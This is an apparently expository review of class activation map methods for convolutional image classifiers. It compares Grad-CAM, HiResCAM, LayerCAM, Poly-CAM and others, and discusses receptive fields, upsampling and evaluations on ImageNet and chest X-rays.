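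It also explains a finding in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), which applied Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to images made from malware. The two methods produced strikingly similar heatmaps for MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network. The paper attributes this to the small size of the last feature maps (7 × 7 cells). Size is unlikely to be the reason, because the two methods can disagree completely on a map of 2 × 2 cells. MobileNetV2 normally averages each feature map before classification, which would make the heatmaps agree at any size.

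Even in a ResNet, the methods can differ if the feature maps come from a slightly earlier point. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, points out that a normalisation step and a ReLU usually come between the last convolutional layer and pooling. The ReLU blocks the gradient in only some cells, so the gradient is no longer uniform.

Cai measured the consequences on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, he multiplied each photograph by its heatmap to darken the unimportant areas, then recorded the percentage by which the network's probability for the predicted class fell. For ResNet-50, the average drop with the last convolutional layer was 16.9% for Grad-CAM and 18.0% for HiResCAM. Changing the layer made a larger difference than changing the method, as the drop was 13.8% with the layer before pooling, where the two methods are identical.

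Object detectors are another exception. A detector gives a separate score to each animal it finds in an aerial photograph, and the gradient of that score should be concentrated around that animal. Averaging the gradient over the whole map would probably highlight the other animals too. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of wildlife monitoring, used HiResCAM and a related method, LayerCAM, for its detector because neither averages the gradients. LayerCAM multiplies cell by cell, as HiResCAM does, but discards negative gradients first.

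### Two photographs of the same class

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, found the same fault in networks whose convolutional layers they left intact, so it is not peculiar to the masked VGG-16, which was deliberately crippled. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, passed each separately through the convolutional layers of VGG11 or ResNet18, and gave each its own copy of the final classification layers. The score for the top-left photograph therefore cannot depend on the other three.

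The photographs at the top left and bottom right belonged to the same class. A faithful heatmap for the top-left score should mark only the top-left photograph, but Grad-CAM marked both, as a method that simply detects features of the class would. The gradient is zero in three quarters of the combined feature maps, but Grad-CAM averages it over the whole grid and uses that average at every position. For example, if the gradient is 1 throughout the top-left quarter, Grad-CAM uses 0.25 everywhere.

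This also happened with ResNet18, although averaging is harmless in the standard version of that network. The modified version pools each photograph's feature maps separately, so the gradient is no longer the same across the grid. Whether Grad-CAM fails therefore depends more on what the network does after the last feature maps than on the type of convolutional layers. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), an extended version of the study, reports the same failure for VGG19 and ResNet-152.

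LayerCAM avoided the error, as did multiplying the gradient by the input. When Rao and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the last feature maps instead of the pixels, they were in effect testing HiResCAM without its ReLU. The resulting heatmaps were almost perfectly confined to the correct photograph, with small losses from enlarging them. Covering regions one at a time also did well, since covering an unconnected photograph cannot change the score. RISE did poorly because it gives equal credit to everything a random mask leaves visible.

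They also ran an easier test with four different classes and an ordinary network that processes the whole grid at once. Grad-CAM did well there on the last feature maps, so an evaluation in which each class appears only once would not have revealed the problem. The right answer in such a test is also uncertain. When the grid contained two breeds of dog, features of one affected the score for the other, so a heatmap that marks both dogs may be correct.

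With the controlled networks, we know for certain only which photographs could have affected the score. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which parts of the top-left photograph the network used, so a heatmap could pass this test and still mark the wrong part of the animal.

### Why randomisation tests miss the error

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, published in 2025, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau note that Grad-CAM passes the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues. This is consistent with their results, because randomising the weights changes Grad-CAM's averages and therefore the heatmap.

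Grad-CAM's averages do not depend on where in the map each weight applies. In a network with a single linear layer after the feature maps, shuffling each map's weights among its cells leaves the heatmap unchanged. Yet the class score might be completely different, and the network might now rely on the bottom of the image instead of the top. A test that shuffled the weights in this way would reveal the error, but a test that replaces all the weights at once does not.

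### What HiResCAM guarantees

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM marks exactly the cells that raise the class score, under two conditions. The network must have only one fully connected layer after its convolutional layers, with or without average pooling in between, and the heatmap must use the last convolutional feature maps. The class score is then

$$y^c=b^c+\sum_k\sum_{i,j}w^c_{k,ij}\,A^k_{ij},$$

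where $b^c$ is the bias. The gradient for each cell is simply its weight $w^c_{k,ij}$, so HiResCAM lists the terms of this sum, added up over the feature maps. Its cells add up to the class score minus the bias.

VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, so the guarantee does not cover it. HiResCAM still scored 0.0 on the masked version because a cell with no connection to the output always has a gradient of zero. That score does not imply that HiResCAM gave the right values to the cells the network did use. HiResCAM multiplies the gradient by the input, as Wan and Choe's adjoint method does, but on the last feature maps, and it has the same limits. For example, it cannot mark a place where the absence of a feature matters.

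The guarantee also concerns cells, not pixels. On the masked VGG-16, the enlarged HiResCAM heatmap was blank from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the image, although the network could use everything down to row 170. The heatmap left out 82 rows, more than a third of the photograph, that could have influenced the score through cells higher up. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point this out. Someone who assumed that the network ignored every blank area would be wrong about these rows, even though HiResCAM scored perfectly in their test.

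Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on ordinary photographs, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that they trained without average pooling. They report that the distance between the heatmap and the locations the network used was always zero for HiResCAM and never zero for Grad-CAM. Relying on the proof, they used HiResCAM's own heatmap to define those locations, so its zero distance is not independent evidence for HiResCAM. The result does show that Grad-CAM's heatmaps differed from the correct division of the score in trained networks where no weights had been set to zero.

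People would probably not have noticed that Grad-CAM was less faithful than HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin showed 250 pairs of heatmaps for ResNet-34 to crowd workers, who did not know which method had produced which. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM as more focused in 80% of the answers and HiResCAM in 13%. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with the outlines of the objects (for ResNet-34, 31.8% against HiResCAM's 29.1%). Grad-CAM's maps were thus more plausible despite being less faithful, and both common ways of judging a heatmap by its appearance would have favoured them.

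In chest CT scans, by contrast, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for two lung abnormalities, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. Draelos and Carin conclude that Grad-CAM falsely suggested that the network had used the wrong organ. The pictures alone cannot establish this, because a network may well use the wrong organ. The conclusion depends on whether HiResCAM's guarantee holds for their network.

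### Shapley values as a justification

Cai offers a theoretical defence of activation maps. He treats each cell position as a player in a game whose payoff is the class score, and removing a player means setting all the feature maps to zero at that position. Computing the exact Shapley values would take far too many runs of the network, so he approximates the score with a linear function based on its gradient at the original feature maps. Under this approximation, each position's Shapley value equals its HiResCAM value.

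This supports multiplying cell by cell, and Grad-CAM only where the two methods coincide, just before global average pooling. Elsewhere, Cai writes, Grad-CAM may give up the Shapley property to preserve more of the content of the feature maps. He accepts this because gradients can be noisy or close to zero, whereas the feature maps reliably keep the layout of the photograph. Averaging reduces noise, but it also removes real differences between positions, such as the difference between those the masked VGG-16 uses and those it doesn't.

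Cai's measurements on the ordinary VGG-16, where the methods differ, favour Grad-CAM's averaging, but its heatmaps also covered more of the image (30.1% against 27.9% for HiResCAM, by his measure), which is an advantage in both of his tests. When he multiplied the photographs by the heatmap, a larger heatmap left more of the photograph visible, and the class probability fell by 22.7% with Grad-CAM and 25.1% with HiResCAM. When he hid the highlighted areas instead, a larger heatmap hid more of the photograph, and the probability fell by 38.7% with Grad-CAM and 35.7% with HiResCAM.

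The straight-line approximation is a more serious weakness of the defence, because it treats the effects of the positions as additive. If the class score is the product of two cells, each with value 1, HiResCAM assigns each cell 1, twice its Shapley value of 1/2.

Cai's method, ShapleyCAM, adds a second-order term that accounts for pairs of positions, and in this example his formula gives each position the correct 1/2. In a network built from ReLUs, however, the class score is piecewise linear, so its second-order term is zero. Cai gets a non-zero term by adding the logarithm of the class probability to the score, so the correction comes from the softmax and not from the way the network combines places in the image. On ResNet-50, his combined quality measure rose only slightly, from 78.64 for Grad-CAM to 78.77 for ShapleyCAM.

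## Enlarging a 7 × 7 heatmap to the size of the photograph

On a standard ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same 7 × 7 heatmap, so averaging the gradients does no harm there. Software then stretches the 49 values over the 50,176 pixels of the photograph, which makes the heatmap look far more detailed than it is. Laying the heatmap over the photograph also assumes that each cell reflects the pixels directly beneath it. This assumption can be wrong, and a finer grid does not necessarily correct the resulting errors in position.

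### What interpolation does to one bright cell

Each cell of a 7 × 7 map stands for a block of 32 × 32 pixels, or 1,024 in all. Painting each block in a single colour would make the coarse grid obvious. Most software uses bilinear interpolation instead, which places each cell's value at the centre of its block and gives every other pixel a weighted average of the nearest values, at most four of them. If one cell has the value 1 and all its neighbours have 0, a pixel at a horizontal distance $d_x$ and a vertical distance $d_y$ from the centre of the block gets

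$$\Big(1-\frac{|d_x|}{32}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{|d_y|}{32}\Big)$$

if both distances are below 32, and 0 otherwise. The value is 1 at the centre of the block, 1/2 in the middle of each side and 1/4 at the corners. The bright spot is 64 pixels wide, and 44% of its total brightness lies outside the block. A contour line at half the maximum has the shape of a rounded diamond. Any bright cell surrounded by zeros produces exactly this diamond, so its smooth outline reveals nothing about the shape of whatever the network responded to.

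Interpolation adds no information, because all 50,176 values are calculated from the original 49. Unless several points tie, the brightest point of a bilinear map is at the centre of one of the 49 blocks, so it marks a spot in the photograph less precisely than it seems to. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, warn that enlarged maps lead non-experts to believe that the method estimated a value for every pixel.

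A bird's eye 20 pixels wide fits inside one block. If the network relies on the eye, the heatmap can at best brighten the whole block, including any part of the beak that lies in it. The heatmap would look much the same if the network relied on the beak.

### Why a cell might reflect the pixels beneath it

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the step from cells to pixels "a huge leap of trust", but defends it as roughly right because convolutional networks preserve local information from layer to layer. A filter's output at a given position depends only on the cells around that position, so each cell still corresponds to a particular region of the photograph.

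The class score does not guarantee that a heatmap cell corresponds to the same relative position in the photograph. Carmichael and colleagues point out that swapping the rows and columns of the last feature maps would destroy this correspondence. In a network that averages each map, the swap would mirror the heatmap along its diagonal without changing any class score. Ordinary networks contain no such swap, but the example shows that a cell's position in the photograph depends on the layers, which simple enlargement ignores.

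The standard ResNet-50 has a small displacement of this kind. The network halves its grid five times, each time keeping every second position in each row and column, starting with the first. The receptive field of the first cell is therefore centred on the top left corner of the photograph, and the centres of neighbouring cells' fields are 32 pixels apart. The enlarged heatmap draws each cell at the centre of its block, about 16 pixels too far to the right and too far down. This shift is small compared with the receptive fields.

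The width of a receptive field grows with each layer according to

$$r_{\text{new}}=r_{\text{old}}+(k-1)\,j,$$

where $k$ is the width of the filter or pooling window and $j$ is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells of the incoming map. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time. The pooling step after them uses windows of 3 × 3 cells, so the field grows to 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels, and the distance between cells doubles to 8. By the fifth convolution the field is 163 pixels wide, and after the last pooling step it is 195. The whole image is only 227 pixels wide, so a single cell can then depend on about three quarters of its area.

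### The effective receptive field

The formula gives the largest region that can affect a cell, however weakly. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured how much of that region matters in a network with AlexNet's design. For each unit, they took the photographs that activated it most and made about 5,000 copies of each, each with an 11 × 11 pixel patch covering a different place. For each photograph, they made a map of how much each patch changed the unit's activation, then centred the maps on the unit's position and averaged them.

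| Layer | Distance between neighbouring cells (pixels) | Theoretical field (pixels) | Measured field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 8 | 19 | 17.9 |
| Second pooling | 16 | 67 | 36.7 |
| Third convolution | 16 | 99 | 51.1 |
| Fourth convolution | 16 | 131 | 60.4 |
| Fifth pooling | 32 | 195 | 70.3 |

The measured field after the last pooling step is only about a third as wide as the theoretical one, which supports the textbook's defence, but it is still more than twice the distance between neighbouring cells. Averaging also obscures displacement in individual photographs, since a cell that responds to something on its left in one image and on its right in another will have a centred field on average.

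Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain that pixels in the middle of the field influence the cell most because they can reach it by many routes through the layers, while pixels at the edge have very few. With three layers of 3-wide filters along a single row, the seven pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes to the output. In two dimensions, the central pixel has 49 routes and a corner pixel has one. If all the weights are equal, the distribution of influence across the field approaches a bell curve as layers are added.

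For $n$ such layers, the theoretical field is $2n+1$ pixels wide, and the standard deviation of the bell curve is $\sqrt{2n/3}$. With 20 layers, two standard deviations on either side of the centre cover about 15 of the field's 41 pixels. With 80 layers, they cover about 29 of 161. The effective field grows with depth but takes up a smaller and smaller share of the theoretical field.

The derivation assumes equal or random weights, so it does not directly describe trained networks. Luo and colleagues also examined two networks before and after training. In one, which labels every part of a street scene, the top layer's theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, while its effective field grew during training from about 100 pixels to almost 150. Each cell in this network stands for a block 16 pixels wide, so the effective field after training is about nine blocks wide and nine high. Deep cells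 are thus roughly local, but much less local than an enlarged heatmap suggests.

Carmichael and colleagues propose drawing each cell's value over its whole theoretical field instead of its block. This includes every pixel that could have affected the value. However, most networks previously used for this kind of explanation have fields that cover the entire image, so the heatmap would be uniform. Carmichael and colleagues therefore also restrict the network to keep its fields small, much as BagNets do. In an existing network, simple enlargement can leave out relevant pixels, while the theoretical field overstates the relevant area because it treats a pixel with one route to the cell the same as a pixel with thousands.

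### Silencing one cell at a time

Average fields do not show where a particular cell gets its information in a particular photograph. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tried to find this source by changing the photograph to suppress the activation of one cell in the 7 × 7 map. They add up the absolute values of all channels at that cell and compute how the sum would change with each pixel. They move the pixels a small step in the direction that lowers the sum, and repeat this 500 times. They then blur the pixel changes, scale them to a maximum of 1, and treat the result as the cell's source.

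In a photograph of a bear, some cells of ResNet101 could be traced to small areas such as the head or an ear, and others to much of the body and the background. The effect of depth was clearest in face recognition. In a 34-layer network, each cell could be traced to an area near its own block. In the 50- and 101-layer versions, the areas were larger, and cells in the top row could be traced to the middle of the face. Zhang and Günther conclude that deeper networks violate the assumption behind enlarged heatmaps and that CAM methods are therefore unreliable.

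Cells certainly respond to pixels outside their blocks, as the size of their receptive fields implies. The evidence that their sources also move away from the blocks consists of pictures of selected examples. Zhang and Günther do not measure how far the sources lie from the blocks, or how often they move away across many photographs. Some of the effect may also come from how they made the pictures. The blur has a standard deviation of 7.7 pixels, so it spreads changes near the border of a block into the next one. Scaling each picture separately makes a faint, scattered source look as strong as a compact one. The sources for cells in the top row would shift towards the middle of the face in any case, because the upper part of those cells' receptive fields lies outside the photograph.

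A more basic problem is that the pixels whose changes most easily reduce a cell to zero are not always the ones that activated it. Suppose a cell computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and the two pixels have the values 3 and 0. The cell's value of 3 comes entirely from the first pixel. But small changes to either pixel have equally large effects, so the search lowers the first pixel to 1.5 and raises the second to 1.5. The resulting map marks both pixels equally. It correctly shows that the cell is sensitive to small changes in the second pixel, but a heatmap is supposed to show what the network used.

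The same paper provides some evidence that Grad-CAM's maps are not badly misplaced as a whole. Zhang and Günther also applied their search to class scores to produce pixel-level heatmaps, which they compared with Grad-CAM's on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They removed the highest-ranked pixels with the ROAD procedure, where a higher score means that the network's performance falls faster. With 10% of the pixels removed, their method scored 0.43 and Grad-CAM 0.27. At 30% the scores were 1.15 and 1.04, and at 50% Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, with 2.26 against 2.17. If the important pixels usually lay far from the highlighted cells, Grad-CAM should have done much worse at 30% and 50%. Its lower score at 10% could come from displacement or from the coarse grid.

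### Changing only what lies outside the highlighted box

*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) measured the position problem on a whole test set. It studied networks that classify a bird by comparing each cell of the last feature maps with learned prototypes of object parts, such as a head. To explain an answer, the software enlarges the grid of similarities and draws a box around the highest values. A viewer will naturally assume that the similarity depends on what is inside the box.

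Sacha and colleagues left the pixels inside the box untouched and searched for changes outside it that would lower the similarity. If the box contained everything that mattered, no such change could succeed. In the standard networks, the changes lowered the highest similarity, by 75% in one illustration, and often moved the box. The effect was smaller in networks based on VGG16 than in those based on ResNet, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to VGG16's narrower receptive fields.

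This is stronger evidence than a few pictures, but the search selects the most damaging background it can find, so the result describes the worst case. The original background may have contributed little. The test also covers only prototype networks, although ordinary classifiers have the same kinds of convolutional layers and their heatmaps are enlarged in the same way.

Training can reduce this dependence. Sacha and colleagues ran each training photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted area masked, and penalised differences between the two similarity maps. Together with training on partly covered photographs, this made the explanations more stable but increased training time by about 40%. The method cannot help explain a network that is already in use.

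### Taking the map from an earlier layer

Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's localisation became progressively worse in earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, even though the finer grids and smaller receptive fields of earlier layers should help with both detail and position. A 56 × 56 map, common in the early stages of a ResNet, has one cell for every 4 × 4 pixels. But early feature maps mostly record edges and textures, which occur all over a photograph. If a map of vertical edges responds to a cat's whiskers and to a fence behind the cat, Grad-CAM has to give both the same weight.

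LayerCAM avoids the shared weight by weighting each cell separately. In *LayerCAM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues report that this produces reliable maps at different depths, which they combine. They evaluated the maps by using them to locate and outline objects in images, with networks trained only with class labels. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) also uses the finer information in early layers, which it describes as noisier, to improve object outlines. Such tests are appropriate for outlining objects, but they do not measure faithfulness.

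HiResCAM's faithfulness guarantee does not cover early layers. In layers closer to the image, the product of gradient and activation more closely resembles gradient times input, which can show the outlines of a photograph even when the network's weights are random. Some of the detail in a sharp map may therefore come from edges in the photograph and have little to do with the class.

### Combining coarse and fine maps

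Many methods therefore use the last layer to locate the evidence roughly and earlier layers to fill in the detail. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation* (Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar et al., 2020) does this to correct the distortions of position that enlargement causes. The method enlarges feature maps from several depths, uses each as a mask on the photograph, and weights each map by the class score that the masked photograph receives. This checks the position to some extent, because a feature map that lies over the wrong pixels would reveal the wrong part of the photograph and probably get a low score. When the method merges the results, however, it removes everything outside the deeper map's active area, so a region that the deepest map misses cannot appear in the final heatmap.

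*Poly-cam* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2024) starts with the heatmap of the last layer, enlarges it to the size of the previous stage, and multiplies it by a map from that stage. It repeats this until the map is as fine as the earliest chosen layer. Before each multiplication, it divides the finer map by its local average. Suppose the coarse map has a value of 0.8 over a block of four finer cells with the values 1, 1, 1 and 5. Their average is 2, so the normalised values are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, and the products are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 2. The average is still 0.8. Apart from the effects of interpolation, the coarse map thus determines how much importance each block gets, and the finer map only distributes it within the block. The method can therefore sharpen a heatmap, but if a coarse cell lies over the wrong pixels, the sharpened heatmap will also place importance on the wrong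 pixels.

Englebert and colleagues used insertion scores (higher is better) and deletion scores (lower is better) to compare the methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with missing pixels filled in from a blurred copy of the photograph. For Poly-CAM, the table gives the results of the version that did best on VGG16. Zoom-CAM also combines several layers.

| Method | VGG16, insertion | VGG16, deletion | ResNet50, insertion | ResNet50, deletion |
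|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| LayerCAM | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Zoom-CAM | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Poly-CAM | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| RISE | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

Poly-CAM did a little better than Grad-CAM on all four measures, which is some evidence that its sharper maps are also more faithful. The gain is small considering how different the maps look, and sharpness alone evidently does not ensure good scores. On ResNet50, RISE's blurry maps did as well as Poly-CAM's, and LayerCAM hardly improved on Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients, which gives every pixel its own value, had the best deletion scores but the worst insertion scores.

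Englebert and colleagues themselves distrust these scores and call visual assessment the "gold standard" for comparing methods, which would make plausibility the final criterion. Their example from industry shows the risk. They trained VGG16 to find defects in photographs of stone tiles, and it wrongly classified two good tiles as defective. For one of them, Poly-CAM highlighted the dark veins in the stone, and the researchers concluded that the network had mistaken the veins for cracks. This is a sensible guess that a coarse heatmap would hardly have suggested so clearly. But the veins are also among the strongest edges in the photograph, and Poly-CAM takes its fine detail from early layers that respond to edges, so it might have highlighted the veins even if they had not caused the error. The researchers could have tested their explanation by painting over the veins and running the network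 again.

Some methods gain detail without using earlier layers. Eshghi and colleagues describe Augmented Grad-CAM, which makes coarse heatmaps for many transformed copies of one photograph and combines them into a finer map. Unlike interpolation, this can add information, because shifting the photograph by half a block puts a small detail in a different place relative to the grid. F-CAM trains a decoder to produce a full-size map, using assumptions about what images look like. This improves the boundaries, but some of the boundary may come from those assumptions, as with the decoders in feature inversion.

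### RefineCAM

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, published in May 2026, takes the idea of combining layers further with a method called RefineCAM. It enlarges the heatmaps of all the chosen layers to the size of the photograph and multiplies them:

$$L^c_{\text{Refine}}=\prod_{l'\ge l}L^c_{l'},$$

where $l$ is the earliest layer and $l'$ runs over that layer and all the deeper ones. A pixel keeps a high value only if every layer gives it one, so noise that appears in a single early layer disappears. The paper acknowledges that the product cannot recover a region that the original maps left out. This applies to position as well, because a misplaced zero in the enlarged 7 × 7 map erases whatever the finer maps show there.

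The researchers scored the results with their own measure, ARCC, which is the harmonic mean of three quantities: a ROAD score, a reward for small maps, and the agreement between a heatmap and a second one made after masking the photograph with the first. They applied RefineCAM to five CAM methods in each of four networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In all three convolutional networks, the average score rose with four of the methods and fell with the fifth, Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation. In ResNet18, for example, the score rose from 0.37 to 0.51 with Grad-CAM++ and from 0.52 to 0.55 with LayerCAM. In Swin-Tiny, a transformer, it fell with four of the five methods.

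A higher ARCC score does not necessarily mean a more faithful map. Multiplying values below 1 makes them smaller, and ARCC directly rewards maps with small values. In one example from the paper, changing a heatmap's contrast without reordering its pixels left the ROAD score at 0.71 but changed ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63. That difference is larger than the gain for Grad-CAM++ on ResNet18. Reporting ROAD separately, before and after refinement, would show how much of the improvement is in faithfulness.

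The comparison also applies the original methods only to the earliest layer, where their maps are noisy. It therefore shows that RefineCAM usually cleans up a fine map, but not that the result is more faithful than the ordinary 7 × 7 heatmap it is meant to replace. The same paper's artificial *Where's Waldo?* images would have suited a comparison with that heatmap well, since a coarse map cannot outline a tiny triangle. The researchers used those images to choose the measure but scored RefineCAM only on photographs.

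## Heatmaps on chest X-rays and the search for wrong cues

Radiologists can outline where a disease shows on an X-ray, and these outlines can be used to check heatmaps. Several groups have made this comparison and found that the heatmaps usually matched the outlines poorly. This is a good reason not to use heatmaps to locate disease, but a heatmap that misses the disease may still explain the network correctly, because the network may have relied on something else. A harder test is whether a heatmap can reveal such a wrong cue to someone who does not suspect it.

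### Seven methods and two teams of radiologists

CheXlocalize is a set of chest X-rays on which radiologists outlined ten findings, such as an enlarged heart, a lung lesion or an implanted device. Its creators trained networks on more than 220,000 X-rays that had labels but no outlines, then made heatmaps for a separate test set of 668. They used Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, EigenCAM, integrated gradients, LRP, occlusion and DeepLIFT, which compares an image with a reference image and divides the difference in class score among the pixels.

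Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark, since radiologists often disagree about where a finding ends. To turn a heatmap into an outline, the researchers kept only the pixels above a cut-off. They then measured the overlap as

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|H\cap R|}{|H\cup R|},$$

where $H$ is the area that the heatmap marks and $R$ the reference area. If the heatmap marks 300 pixels, the reference covers 200 and they share 100, the overlap is 100/400 = 0.25. The researchers also recorded the hit rate, which is how often the heatmap's highest point fell inside the reference outline.

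Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally did best, but its average overlap was 24% lower than that of the benchmark radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% lower. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76% lower. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its overlap was more than twice that of the radiologists. This probably has more to do with the vague edges of consolidation than with Grad-CAM's accuracy, since its hit rate was not significantly better than the radiologists' for any finding.

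Size and shape explained much of the variation. The researchers scaled each property from 0 to 1 and fitted a separate line for each. Overlap rose by 0.57 from the smallest findings to the largest. It fell by 0.43 from the least to the most elongated, and by 0.26 as outlines became less rectangular. The number of separate places where a finding appeared had no clear effect on overlap.

For example, the network was almost perfect at recognising implanted devices, which include thin tubes and wires. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.969 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But Grad-CAM's overlap was only 0.163, and its highest point fell on a device in about 36% of cases. The coarse grid of the last feature maps explains at least some of this, because its cells are too wide to trace a thin wire.

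Overlap also tended to be higher when the network was more confident, but the rank correlation across all findings was 0.285, too weak for a confident prediction to show that a particular heatmap is accurate.

### A mask that is the same for every patient

Overlap scores can be misleading because many diseases tend to occur in the same parts of the chest. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) therefore includes a comparison that uses no information about the patient. The average of all the outlines in the training and validation sets serves as the mask for every test image.

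They tested eight heatmap methods on two collections of X-rays. One had outlines of pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and the other had boxes around pneumonia. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be 1 for a perfect map. Precision is the share of the marked pixels that belong to the finding, and recall is the share of the finding that the map marks.

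| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed integrated gradients (lowest heatmap score) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| The same average mask for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI (highest heatmap score) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the finding | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which sums integrated gradients over image regions, was the only method that did significantly better than the average mask in both tests. On pneumonia, the other seven methods scored below the average mask. A heatmap can therefore get a respectable score by marking where a disease usually appears, even if the network relied on a different part of the patient's X-ray.

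XRAI also shows why a high overlap score is weak evidence of faithfulness. When Arun and colleagues replaced all the network's weights with random ones, XRAI's maps did not change enough to pass their test on either collection. XRAI takes the shapes of its regions from the image itself, so some of its success in outlining disease may have little to do with what the network learned.

A method passed this test if its maps for the trained and random networks were less alike than its maps for two different patients. Guided backpropagation passed on both collections, although its maps had hardly changed in the earlier ImageNet experiments. A method that draws much of the image may produce quite similar maps for any two chests, which would make the test easy to pass, but the test is strict for a method with noisy maps.

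Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to find or outline disease when a doctor wants to know where it is. The scores support this advice. But such a network would not explain a separate classifier's prediction, which is what heatmaps were invented to do.

More recent studies often ask doctors to judge the maps instead of measuring overlap. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps, found that 95 corresponded at least partly to the expected abnormality, and gave the maps an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from correctly classified images, so the review does not show how the maps look when the network is wrong. Partial correspondence is also a much easier standard to meet than overlap with an outline of the abnormality.

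A stricter review gave the opposite impression. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* describes a blinded test in which a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps from a three-dimensional ResNet. Only 37 maps marked the slice that contained the lesion, and none marked the lesion's core. The test used three-dimensional scans rather than chest X-rays, and one person judged the maps, but neither fact can explain away such a poor result.

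### Reasons for good and bad overlap

The CheXlocalize paper gives three possible explanations for poor overlap between a heatmap and a radiologist's outline. The network may have used the right area while the heatmap showed the wrong one, the heatmap may have correctly shown that the network used the wrong area, or both may be at fault. Measuring the overlap does not distinguish between these cases.

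Good overlap is just as ambiguous. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, so many X-rays with this label show one. A network could learn to recognise the drain and miss the disease in untreated patients, for whom the diagnosis matters most. The drain usually runs through the same part of the chest as the trapped air, so a coarse heatmap over the drain would agree with the radiologist's outline.

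The outlines therefore show where the disease is, but not whether the network relied on it. To test an explanation of the network, researchers need cases in which they know it relied on something other than the disease.

### Planted cues: a tag, stripes and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, created such cases by adding wrong cues to training images. They mention a real example, a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Their own experiments used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. Each planted cue appeared with only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the hospital tag "MGH" appeared only on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The other cues were a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background.

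They tested whether a network relied on a cue by adding the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images then moved to the cue's class, they counted the network as relying on it. A normal network had to stay below 10% for every cue and class. This test gives much better ground truth than an outline of the disease, because it directly measures the trained network's response to the cue.

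The heatmaps came from plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM. Each map was scored on its similarity to an ideal map that marks only the cue, where 1 means the two are identical. The table gives the results for the tag, including those for normal networks that received images with the tag but did not use it.

| Method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
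|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Someone who already suspects the tag can see that the heatmaps highlight it when the network relies on it. But the maps also highlight the tag when the network does not rely on it, and in the dog photographs they do so almost as strongly. With plain gradients, the dog network that did not use the tag even produced maps closer to the ideal "tag only" map than the network that did. A bright tag on a heatmap is therefore a reason to test whether the network depends on the tag, for instance by removing it, but is not yet evidence that it does.

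The exact scores are hard to interpret because most of the ideal map is blank, so any map with large blank areas will resemble it to some extent. Comparing the columns is more informative than looking at any single score.

All four methods did badly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. A blur has no sharp outline, and it lies in an area that a network might use for other reasons. A heatmap shows which area the network used but not which property it detected there, so if the map marks the background behind a dog, the network may have used grass, a fence or the blur.

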